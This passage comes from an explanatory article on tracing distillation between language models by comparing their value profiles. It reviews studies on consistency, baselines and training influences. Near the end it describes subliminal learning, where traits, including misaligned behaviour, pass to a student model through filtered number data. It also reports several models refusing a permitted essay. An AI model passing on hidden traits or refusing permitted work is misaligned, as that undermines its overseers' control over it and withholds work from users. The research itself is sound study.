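One reply is that the model's values did not change, while its guess about what to write did. A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what a typical Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter may draft for clients she disagrees with. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate these possibilities. Their correlation of 0.96 also shows that much remains constant, but much of that consists of rankings that nearly any assistant would share, which limits how much it helps in tracing ancestry.

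Other evidence suggests that more specific views can be stable too. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked several models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) queried each of 106 models 150,000 times. They argue that a model's answers vary around a stable centre, so they treat its profile as a distribution rather than a single set of scores. By their measure, the spread was 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude's average would probably take more repeats to estimate precisely.

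Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside a model for preferences that stay the same whichever character it plays. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks and found a pattern in its internal activity that predicted which tasks it preferred as an ordinary assistant. They then told the model to act as other characters, including an evil one whose preferences ran slightly opposite to the assistant's. The same pattern partly predicted the evil character's preferences (a correlation of 0.24), and strengthening it for one task while weakening it for the other could largely control which task each character chose. The characters seem to share some of the model's internal representation of what they favour, even though they can favour different things. The researchers found no clear set of preferences that held across all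 the characters.

A model's stable choices may also have little influence on what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred work written for an outcome the model had ranked highly over work written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the model to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Likewise, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured with direct questions did not consistently account for how models played strategic games.

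These results weaken the claim that a profile describes a model's goals, but tracing ancestry only requires a stable pattern of choices. An investigator can strengthen the test by measuring both models in several contexts, because a copied model might also reproduce how the other's answers change between contexts. She would have to discount changes that unrelated models also make, such as the drift towards poorer countries in vlog scripts.

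### What to fix in advance

With so many settings that affect the answers, an investigator could try several and report the one that makes two models look most alike. Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which researchers publish their method before collecting data. For a value profile, the plan should cover at least these points:

- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. It should be identical for every model, and the plan should list any contexts to test besides the neutral one.
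- The language of the questions and of the instructions around them. If the models come from different countries, testing in two languages guards against mistaking a weakness in one of them for a difference in values.
- The answer format, including the order of the options, whether a neutral answer is available, and whether the model reasons before it replies.
- The treatment of refusals. Five of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested refused certain World Values Survey items in all 20 attempts, and the researchers left those models out of that comparison. Another approach is to compare two models only on questions that both answer and to report refusals separately, since a change in what a model refuses can look like a change in its values.
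- The number of repeats for each question and the temperature. Ten repeats in each order is a reasonable start, with more for models whose answers vary widely.

The plan should also require a test-retest score for each model, which is the correlation between its profiles from two complete runs under identical conditions. This score limits how similar two models can appear. If the random errors in their profiles are unrelated, the observed correlation will be roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two test-retest scores. For example, if one model scores 0.9 and the other 0.6, their measured profiles would correlate at only about 0.73 even if their underlying values were identical. An observed correlation of 0.7 would then be close to the maximum, but if both models scored 0.98, it would indicate a real difference.

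## Comparing value profiles against unrelated models

Suppose an investigator carefully measures the value profiles of a suspected teacher and student and finds that they correlate at 0.95. That may be an ordinary score for any two modern assistants answering the same questions, so it is not necessarily strong evidence of a connection.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowing But Not Doing* that very high similarity scores can be common. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible responses, each expressing one of ten basic values such as security, power or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions built from these responses, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The counts for every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The average for 47 human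 participants also correlated with the average for the models at 0.99, so a correlation this high can arise without distillation.

Individual participants agreed with each other much less, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is probably noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, and people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 69% of the time. The models' near-perfect correlations also depend on reducing thousands of choices to ten numbers, so two models could disagree on many individual questions and still choose "security" equally often.

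Models differ much more on harder questions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. The researchers rated how strongly the answers of 12 models favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6, and found that most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok both favoured efficiency.

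An investigator's choice of questions can therefore make models look alike or different. The most useful questions are those that each model answers consistently but on which unrelated models disagree. She should choose them using models other than the two under suspicion, or she may select questions that happen to support her case. OpenAI's models and Grok both favor efficiency, which shows that a leaning can separate some companies' models from others without being unique to one company.

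### Similarity rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that models' values are growing more alike. They fitted utilities for 500 outcomes to the choices of 23 models, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary, and calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, had more similar utilities, even across model families. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and found that the spread of their utilities shrank as scores rose. They call this pattern utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it, but they did not test this.

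Part of the rise may be due to measurement noise. In the same experiments, a single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, so the estimates for small models are probably noisier. Since noise makes two profiles look less alike, similarity could appear to rise with capability even if the underlying values were equally close throughout. Correcting each pair's similarity for the models' test-retest scores would show how much of the trend remains.

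A partial replication on newer models gave mixed results. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from 10 providers choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. More capable models again chose more consistently. When the tasks were questions to answer, the median correlation between two models' rankings of ten question types was about 0.79, and all 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and product recommendations. When the tasks came from nine sectors of the economy, the typical correlation fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and some pairs were near zero or slightly negative. But correlations between random rankings of nine items have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the correlation for any one pair of models is weak evidence of how similar their preferences are.

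Agreement also varied with the setting. When asked to write whatever they liked, the models produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". The models agreed less when given free time with a computer and web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended towards mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Someone who had tested only Claude and Gemini might have thought this shared interest was a peculiarity that linked them.

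In the job experiment, Wang and colleagues found that strong models tended to resemble each other, as did weak models. Release date may matter too. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out from 120 web documents. Two models from 2024 agreed at 0.056 on the study's scale, and two from 2026 agreed at 0.178, more than four times the agreement between two readers. Picking sentences is not a test of values, but the result suggests that a baseline can go out of date quickly. If the controls are older or weaker than the suspected pair, two strong recent models may look related only because both are strong and recent.

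### Why Chinese models resemble American respondents

Allegations of distillation mostly concern Chinese companies and American models, so similarities between the two countries' models can easily look like evidence of distillation. Haslett and colleagues studied 20 models, half from each country, and calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and those of individual Chinese and American respondents. On both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey, every model they compared was closer to the American respondents.

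On the World Values Survey, the models were more similar to American respondents than to Chinese respondents, by about 0.30 on average. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (roughly 0.285 against 0.315). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a model's country of origin had no detectable effect on the gap. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling the models that they were Chinese only slightly reduced their lean toward American respondents.

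A few subjects contributed noticeably to the result. Like the American respondents, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and improperly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the models shared the Americans' high ratings for care. Leaving out the care statements reduced the models' lean toward the Americans by about a third, and leaving out any other subject did not reduce it. That questionnaire does not distinguish the two populations very well, since even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents, but the models' lean was much larger.

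Distillation could explain these results, because a Chinese model trained on GPT's answers might absorb GPT's American lean. Shared web text could also explain them, since about half of it is in English, according to an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite. Shared aims are a third possible explanation, because developers in both countries train assistants to avoid harm, and a model trained that way may rate care highly. All three explanations predict that models from both countries will lean American and that country of origin will make little difference. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same question open. The six American and Chinese models it tested all gave their highest moral ratings to outcomes based on care and virtue, and gave lower ratings to libertarian ones.

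Evidence for distillation would have to be more specific, such as several odd judgments that a Chinese model shares with one American model but not with other American models. Comparing models with human populations can't reveal such overlap, because two models can be equally close to American respondents and still differ from each other in many ways.

### Subtracting the consensus

An investigator can find such odd judgments by subtracting the answers that models generally give from each model's answers. Suppose she has scored four outcomes for many models on a common scale. The consensus is the average score for each outcome. Models A and C are both close to the consensus but differ from it in opposite directions.

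| Outcome | Consensus | Model A | Model C | A minus consensus | C minus consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disease is cured | 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| A town gets a new park | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| A library closes | −1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| A flood destroys homes | −2 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Each column averages zero, so the Pearson correlation of two columns is the sum of their products divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. For the full profiles of A and C, this is 9.64 / √(11.56 × 9.16), or about 0.94, which is high because both models prefer a cure to a flood. The correlation of their deviations from the consensus is −1, meaning that the two models depart from the consensus in opposite directions.

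Suppose a model B departs from the consensus in the same direction as A but half as far, by 0.15 each time. Its full profile correlates with A's at just under 1.00, and its deviations correlate with A's at exactly 1. The full-profile correlation therefore differs by only about 0.06 between a model that shares A's deviations and one that reverses them. Measurement error or a change in the questions could easily hide a difference that small.

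The investigator averages the scores on each item across a set of reference models, subtracts that average from every model's score, and then subtracts each model's own mean from the result. The correlation between two models' residual profiles measures how similarly they differ from the reference models.

Subtracting the average changes the correlations, so zero is not the right baseline for unrelated models. If A and C were the only models in the average, it would lie halfway between them, and their deviations from it would always be exact opposites. With n models whose deviations are about the same size, the average correlation between two different models is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.14 for eight models. Leaving the suspected pair out of the average has the opposite effect, because any error in the average then enters both residual profiles and makes them look more alike. If the average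 comes from six other models, two unrelated models would typically correlate at about +0.14. Comparing the suspected pair with control pairs treated in exactly the same way corrects for either effect.

The choice of reference models can also hide a real connection. If half of them were trained on the suspected teacher's outputs, their consensus will include some of the teacher's peculiarities, and subtracting it will remove part of the evidence. Using only one model from each developer reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because models can be trained on the outputs of other developers' models.

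Deviations are harder to measure reliably than full profiles because they are smaller. If the random error in each of A's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, A's full profile would still have a test-retest score of about 0.97. Its deviations would score only about 0.5, because the error would be as large as the deviations. An investigator should therefore calculate test-retest scores for the deviations as well.

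### Building a baseline from many pairs

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, built the kind of baseline needed here, but for word predictions rather than values. They gave 250 factual prompts to 32 models and recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near the end of its computation. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. To correct for overlap that arises regardless of the prompt, they subtracted the overlap between one model's list for one prompt and another model's list for a different prompt.

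| How the two models are related | Average overlap | Overlap after subtraction | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documented connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Different sizes within one lineage group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Trained separately on the same data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |

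The value profiles of models with no documented relationship still overlapped a good deal, though some of these models may have had an undocumented one. Models trained separately on the same data were at least as similar as fine-tuned models and their bases. This suggests that shared training data can produce as much similarity as descent, although each group had only three pairs. A random pair from the same lineage group scored higher than a random pair from different groups about 86% of the time, so Wu and colleagues treat their averages as reference ranges, not as thresholds for deciding a single case.

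The 496 possible pairs provide less information than 496 independent comparisons would, because each model appears in 31 of them and one unusual model can shift many scores at once. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the lineage labels among the 32 models 10,000 times. The shuffled groups almost never showed as large a gap as the real ones.

An investigator could do the same with residual value profiles. Suppose she chooses 20 control models from different developers, similar to the suspects in capability and release date. She measures all the models in the same context, because Trhlik and colleagues found that context alone can rearrange a model's preferences. The controls form 190 pairs. If eight of those pairs are at least as similar as the suspected teacher and student, then about 4% of apparently unrelated pairs are that similar. To estimate the probability that the suspects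 are unrelated, she would also need to know how often related pairs are that similar and how common related pairs are.

The 4% figure also applies only if she had a reason to suspect this pair before looking at the scores. If she had searched 190 pairs for the most similar one, she should have expected about eight to score this high even if none were related. In that case, the fair comparison would be with the highest score from a similar search among unrelated models.

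### Recognising a model and tracing its ancestry

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) provide some evidence in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* that residual profiles contain a usable signal. They asked eight models to judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies, which gave 48 profiles, one for each model in each language. They then checked which of the other 47 profiles each one most resembled. If a model has distinctive moral judgments that stay consistent across languages, each of its profiles should most resemble one of its own profiles in another language.

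With raw correlations, the closest match for 25 of the 48 profiles was the same model in another language. Subtracting the average judgment of each story in each language, and each model's own mean, raised the number to 39. Choosing matches at random would give about five. The subtraction helped by removing what the models had in common. Nearly every model condemned the serious violations and accepted the harmless acts, so raw correlations were high throughout, averaging 0.88 for the same model in two languages and 0.81 for two models in the same language. On stories about serious violations alone, a model was no closer to itself in another language than to other models in the same language. The acceptable and contested stories were the ones that helped tell models apart.

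The result depended heavily on the answer format. The 39 matches came from fixed labels, where a model chose a letter standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". When models answered in a free sentence, only 15 of the 48 profiles matched. This may be because free sentences put about 81% of the story scores at one end of the scale or the other, compared with 49% for labels, which left fewer small differences to identify a model by. Some models were also easier to recognise than others. The residual profiles of GPT-6.1 sol correlated at 0.69 to 0.97 across languages, while those of GPT-6 luna correlated at about zero to 0.54.

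Answer habits can also be mistaken for moral judgments. Asked "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", a model may say "yes" to mean either that it agrees or that it disagrees, depending on the language and wording. When the researchers scored the opening "yes" or "no" by a fixed rule, the score contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% of replies to plain ones. Two models that share a convention for answering negative questions could therefore appear to share a moral outlook. Asking about both "right" and "wrong" and reversing the order of the options averages out several other habits, such as a general preference for "no".

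In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. A program trained on some of the runs identified the model behind other runs 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The pattern of unanswered questions alone was enough to identify the model at least two-thirds of the time.

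The most similar profiles did not reliably come from the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the closest pair, as one would expect of two models from the same company. But the profiles of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly differed, and Flash left 17% of the questions unanswered while Flash-Lite left only 2%. Some pairs of one Chinese and one non-Chinese model were closer than pairs within either group. A family tree drawn from these profiles would have put the two Claude models together but might have assigned the two Gemini models to different companies.

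A value profile may identify a model without revealing which model it learned from, much as a fingerprint identifies a person but gives almost no information about their parents. Recognising a model requires deviations that are stable and distinctive. Tracing its ancestry also requires that those deviations pass from teacher to student and are rare among models that did not learn from that teacher. When 39 of 48 profiles were matched to the same model, the correct match was always that model answering in another language, so the 81% success rate measures recognition rather than detection of distillation.

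A test of whether value profiles reveal ancestry would use student models with documented teachers, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen base model trained on R1's outputs. The values it shares with R1 would be evidence of distillation if its residual profile were closer to R1's than the base model's was, and if training the same base on another teacher's outputs did not produce the same shift toward R1.

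## Tracing shared values to training texts, preference data and developers' rules

If a student model's expressed values become more like those of its supposed teacher during training, distillation is one possible explanation. Another is that the models' developers used similar pretraining text, the same post-training data or similar written rules. These causes act at different stages of training and affect values on different subjects, so an investigator can look for the pattern each would leave.

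### Pretraining text

A base model tends to pick up whatever position on a subject is common in its training text, so two base models can end up alike without training on the same documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose pretraining data do not overlap. They sampled documents and used language models to classify whether each one supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. All the pretraining datasets leaned the same way on every policy, and their stances correlated at 0.96 on average. The datasets differed mainly in how strongly they leaned, especially on economic and foreign policy.

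The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average, and Olmo 3's base model already reached about 0.9. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were invalid. Each correlation is based on only eight policies and can't establish that the data caused the stances. Because the datasets contain such similar stances, a model's stances would probably correlate almost as well with those in a dataset it had never seen.

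A stronger test is to change the training text and see whether the model changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset of web text, for passages that match news articles scripted by the Chinese government or articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese portion and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed those sites would miss most of the text.

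The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on little Chinese text, using one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or other web text. Each version received ordinary post-training in English afterwards. Almost 80% of the time, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese about China more favourably to the government than the original model did. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

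Commercial models show a similar pattern. When Waight and colleagues put the same questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time. When another model judged the answers about China, it chose the Chinese-language answer 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers also tested models on 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a language. Models answering in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government if the country's press was less free.

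The audits can't establish the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, and Chinese text that the state did not influence may also favor China. But the Llama experiment shows that state-influenced text can produce the effect. If a Chinese assistant and GPT-4o both praise Chinese institutions when asked in Chinese, an investigator has little reason to suspect distillation. Many unrelated models are likely to share that leaning and to show it less in English.

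Pretraining can also make models differ in lasting ways. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction datasets. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The study measured biases in reasoning rather than values, but the same swap would work for value profiles, and it separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, which are usually hard to tell apart.

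*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all seven base models it examined already represented five moral concerns internally. Post-training changed these representations in ways that differed between model families.

### Fine-tuning on the same answers

The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through this step. At regular points during training, they asked the models questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", using a set of 550 questions on 11 subjects. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the subject.

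The choice of dataset made a large difference. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, that probability barely changed, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Each shift was toward the dataset's most common stance. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

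Two companies that fine-tuned on WildChat could therefore end up with similarly noncommittal assistants, even if neither copied the other and both only wanted a model that follows instructions.

Fine-tuning data may also strengthen leanings that a model already has. Ceron and colleagues found that the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was less than two to one in Olmo 3's pretraining data but more than six to one in its supervised fine-tuning data. The model's stances leaned the same way from the base model onward. A resemblance between models that grows during post-training may therefore have begun earlier.

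### A common judge

Preference datasets can also lead models to share values, because one strong model can label the training pairs for many other models. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which looks for more efficient ways to choose the pairs, still uses a large language model instead of people to label them.

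None of GPT-4's four criteria directly concerns politics or morality. But an answer about euthanasia can seem "helpful" because it respects the user's choice or because it urges caution, and GPT-4 had to judge which was more helpful.

How much such decisions change a student depends on where it starts. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for an ideal version of preference training. Suppose the judge gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B. It follows from their formula that

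odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(β(r_A − r_B))

where β controls how much the scores count. Say the last factor is 3. A model that chose A 80% of the time had odds of 4 to 1, which become 12 to 1, or about 92%. A model that chose A 20% of the time goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. The judge has moved both models toward A, yet they still disagree about which answer is better. If the judge scores the two answers equally, the factor is 1 and neither model changes.

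Training with a common judge could change two models' values in similar ways even if their final values differ widely. An investigator with access to both models' earlier checkpoints should therefore compare how their values changed as well as their final values.

Models trained with the same preference dataset may still have been scored by different standards. Developers often train a reward model on the preference labels, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the values of the language model they are built from. They tested reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built from Llama gave higher scores to "Freedom". The difference was already present in the pretrained models.

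The researchers then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. The gap between them narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs, and reward models built from Qwen remained distinct from both even after 100,000. These experiments covered only a few model families and mostly one contrast, between words about individual achievement and words about relationships, but they show that training on the same preference data does not necessarily erase differences that come from the base models.

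Common preference datasets may also carry a weak signal about values. Bhatia and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and another public dataset, HH-RLHF, using three different algorithms, and concluded that values changed little. The preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style and length. But that conclusion understates some of the results. With one algorithm, UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

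When the researchers made pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, the effect of training depended on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. The classic method, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, hardly changed it. Two models can therefore train on the same dataset even though it strongly affects the values of only one of them.

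Counts by Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, suggest that ordinary preference data has such mixed effects because pairs that reward a value and pairs that penalise it largely cancel out. They combined UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and two other public datasets and had a model label the values in each answer. Among pairs where only one answer expressed honesty, that answer was preferred 14,286 times and rejected 17,197 times. For fairness, the split was 6,286 to 6,132.

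To strengthen the signal, the researchers selected the pairs for one value at a time and swapped labels where needed so that training always rewarded that value. The value then appeared more often in the models' writing, but training alone affected base models much more than finished assistants. Rewarding one value also increased related ones. For example, rewarding justice brought more fairness, and rewarding creativity brought more talk of innovation. If two models both favor justice and fairness, an investigator shouldn't count that as two independent coincidences.

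### Predicting the effect of a dataset

If researchers could predict how a dataset will change a model's values, they could check whether a shared dataset explains a particular resemblance between models. Attempts to do this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 have been somewhat inconclusive. Researchers first measured the model's values after each stage of training, using the value conflicts that Zhang and colleagues had written to compare 12 leading models. The largest changes came during supervised fine-tuning on instructions, when the model became more cautious, and during preference training, when it became less cautious. The change during preference training fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning settles a model's values.

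To predict such changes, the researchers estimated the direction in which each training example would push the model. They tried three kinds of evidence: the adjustments that training would make to the model, the difference between its internal activity on two answers, and a numerical representation of the answers' meaning. They averaged the results over a dataset and checked which values the average favoured. Most predictions were better than chance, but several failed. In one case, a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo 3 less cautious. The dataset's preferred answers were safer than its rejected ones but much less safe than what the model would have written by itself.

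Refusals explain much of what the method did predict. In the original test, the answer that most strongly favours a value such as intellectual property rights is often a refusal to help. A model that refuses a lot therefore scores highly on many protective values at once, so two assistants that agree on a dozen of these values may share only a tendency to refuse. Claude models strongly tended to rank values higher when they were associated with refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them lower. The researchers wrote a second test with requests that were less likely to be refused and sample answers that contained no refusals. Value changes were less closely tied to refusal on this test but still linked to it, perhaps because a broader trait of caution lies behind both.

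### Developers' written rules

Many developers write a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets out how their models should behave. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to use such a document in training. A model can criticise and revise its own answers according to the principles, or grade answers against them to produce rewards. Developers can also teach a model to reason through the rules before it replies.

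Similar rules can produce similar values even if the companies share no data. Suppose two companies each tell their assistants not to take sides on abortion. Each company writes its own practice questions and uses its own model to grade the answers. Both assistants learn to set out the main positions and decline to choose. The resemblance should be strongest on subjects that the rules cover. The rules would not explain a shared preference on an unrelated subject, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak.

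Several model families become more neutral after post-training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models' political stances using politicians' social media posts, and compared base models with their post-trained versions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may have intended this. But training on WildChat also made models more neutral, so a shared source of example answers could have had the same effect.

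Post-training does not make models more alike on every subject. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. After post-training, Llama and, to a lesser degree, Qwen favored personal preferences more, while DeepSeek and Mistral models followed cultural norms more. A developer might reasonably want a model to respect both users and convention, and wanting to build a good assistant does not determine which takes priority.

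Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models from leading companies more than 300,000 requests that set values against each other, and over 220,000 of these produced a significant disagreement between at least two models. These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, since the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The models agreed more on some plainly dangerous subjects. For example, all of them refused more often when a request raised a risk of child grooming. On some values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, the models did not divide neatly by company.

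The five OpenAI models in the study were trained under the same rules, yet they diverged strongly on about 26,000 requests, not counting near-duplicates. Some of the rules conflict, and others leave room for interpretation. When three models from different companies judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

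Models can also agree on an answer that seems to break their developer's rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers considered a breach of OpenAI's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum. An investigator therefore can't assume that a shared answer comes from a written rule just because the rule covers the subject.

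Training on developers' rules may affect what a model says about its values more than what it does. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on a written charter between pretraining and post-training. When the later examples were ambiguous, the models followed the charter 90% of the time, but a small amount of conflicting data undermined this behavior. The models still stated the charter's motives when asked. Two assistants with similar rules might therefore give matching answers to a questionnaire but behave differently on real tasks.

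### What each explanation predicts

An investigator can use these differences if she can test both the base models and the finished assistants. That is possible for many open models but not for most commercial ones. In the table below, "unusual" is relative to unrelated models of similar age and capability. "Arbitrary quirks" are preferences that no developer would have reason to teach, such as a fondness for a particular animal.

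| Explanation | Unusual similarity between base models? | Unusual similarity after post-training? | Shared arbitrary quirks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pretraining text | Yes | Often, unless post-training hides it | Sometimes, but other models trained on similar text should share them |
| Same example answers in fine-tuning | No | Yes, often early in fine-tuning | Possibly, if the answers contain them |
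| Preference data from a common judge | No | Yes, mainly as similar changes from different starting points | Possibly, but only where the judge's scores favour them |
| Similar written rules | No | Yes, on subjects that the rules cover | No |
| One model distilled from the other | No | Yes | Possibly, depending on what passes from teacher to student |
| One model built from the other's weights | Yes, if they share a base | Yes, unless later training removes it | Yes, unless later training removes them |

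The "No" entries assume that the developers kept post-training material out of pretraining. If they mixed a popular assistant's answers into the pretraining text, the base models could already share that assistant's values.

Distillation and training on a shared set of example answers are the hardest to tell apart. For example, the answers in WildChat come from OpenAI's models, so a developer that trains on them is distilling those models, even if it has never had an OpenAI account.

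## Testing what a student model takes from its teacher

A value profile can reveal distillation only if the teacher's values pass to the student along with the skills the developer wanted. Where the teacher's answers state opinions, the student can learn them directly, as when training on Alpaca made a Llama model more supportive of immigration. But in most of the campaigns Anthropic alleged, developers collected answers about coding and reasoning, which seldom mention topics like immigration. To test whether such answers also pass on values, researchers train students on the outputs of a teacher whose values they know, usually because they gave it those values.

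### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for instance with a system prompt telling it that it loves owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers and asked the student about its favourite animal. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without that training. Traits also passed through computer code and simple mathematical working, and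 they included misaligned behaviour as well as favourite animals.

The traits were mostly simple, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers called for more work on how a model might learn complex traits this way. A fondness for owls is much narrower than a moral outlook. Still, the experiment shows that filtering opinions out of a dataset doesn't guarantee that the student won't acquire any.

### Why the starting point matters

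Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences largely failed to transmit a trait unless the teacher and student came from the same base model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start as copies of one model with weights w. Giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount d. For a given prompt, J is the matrix of how much each part of the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jd.

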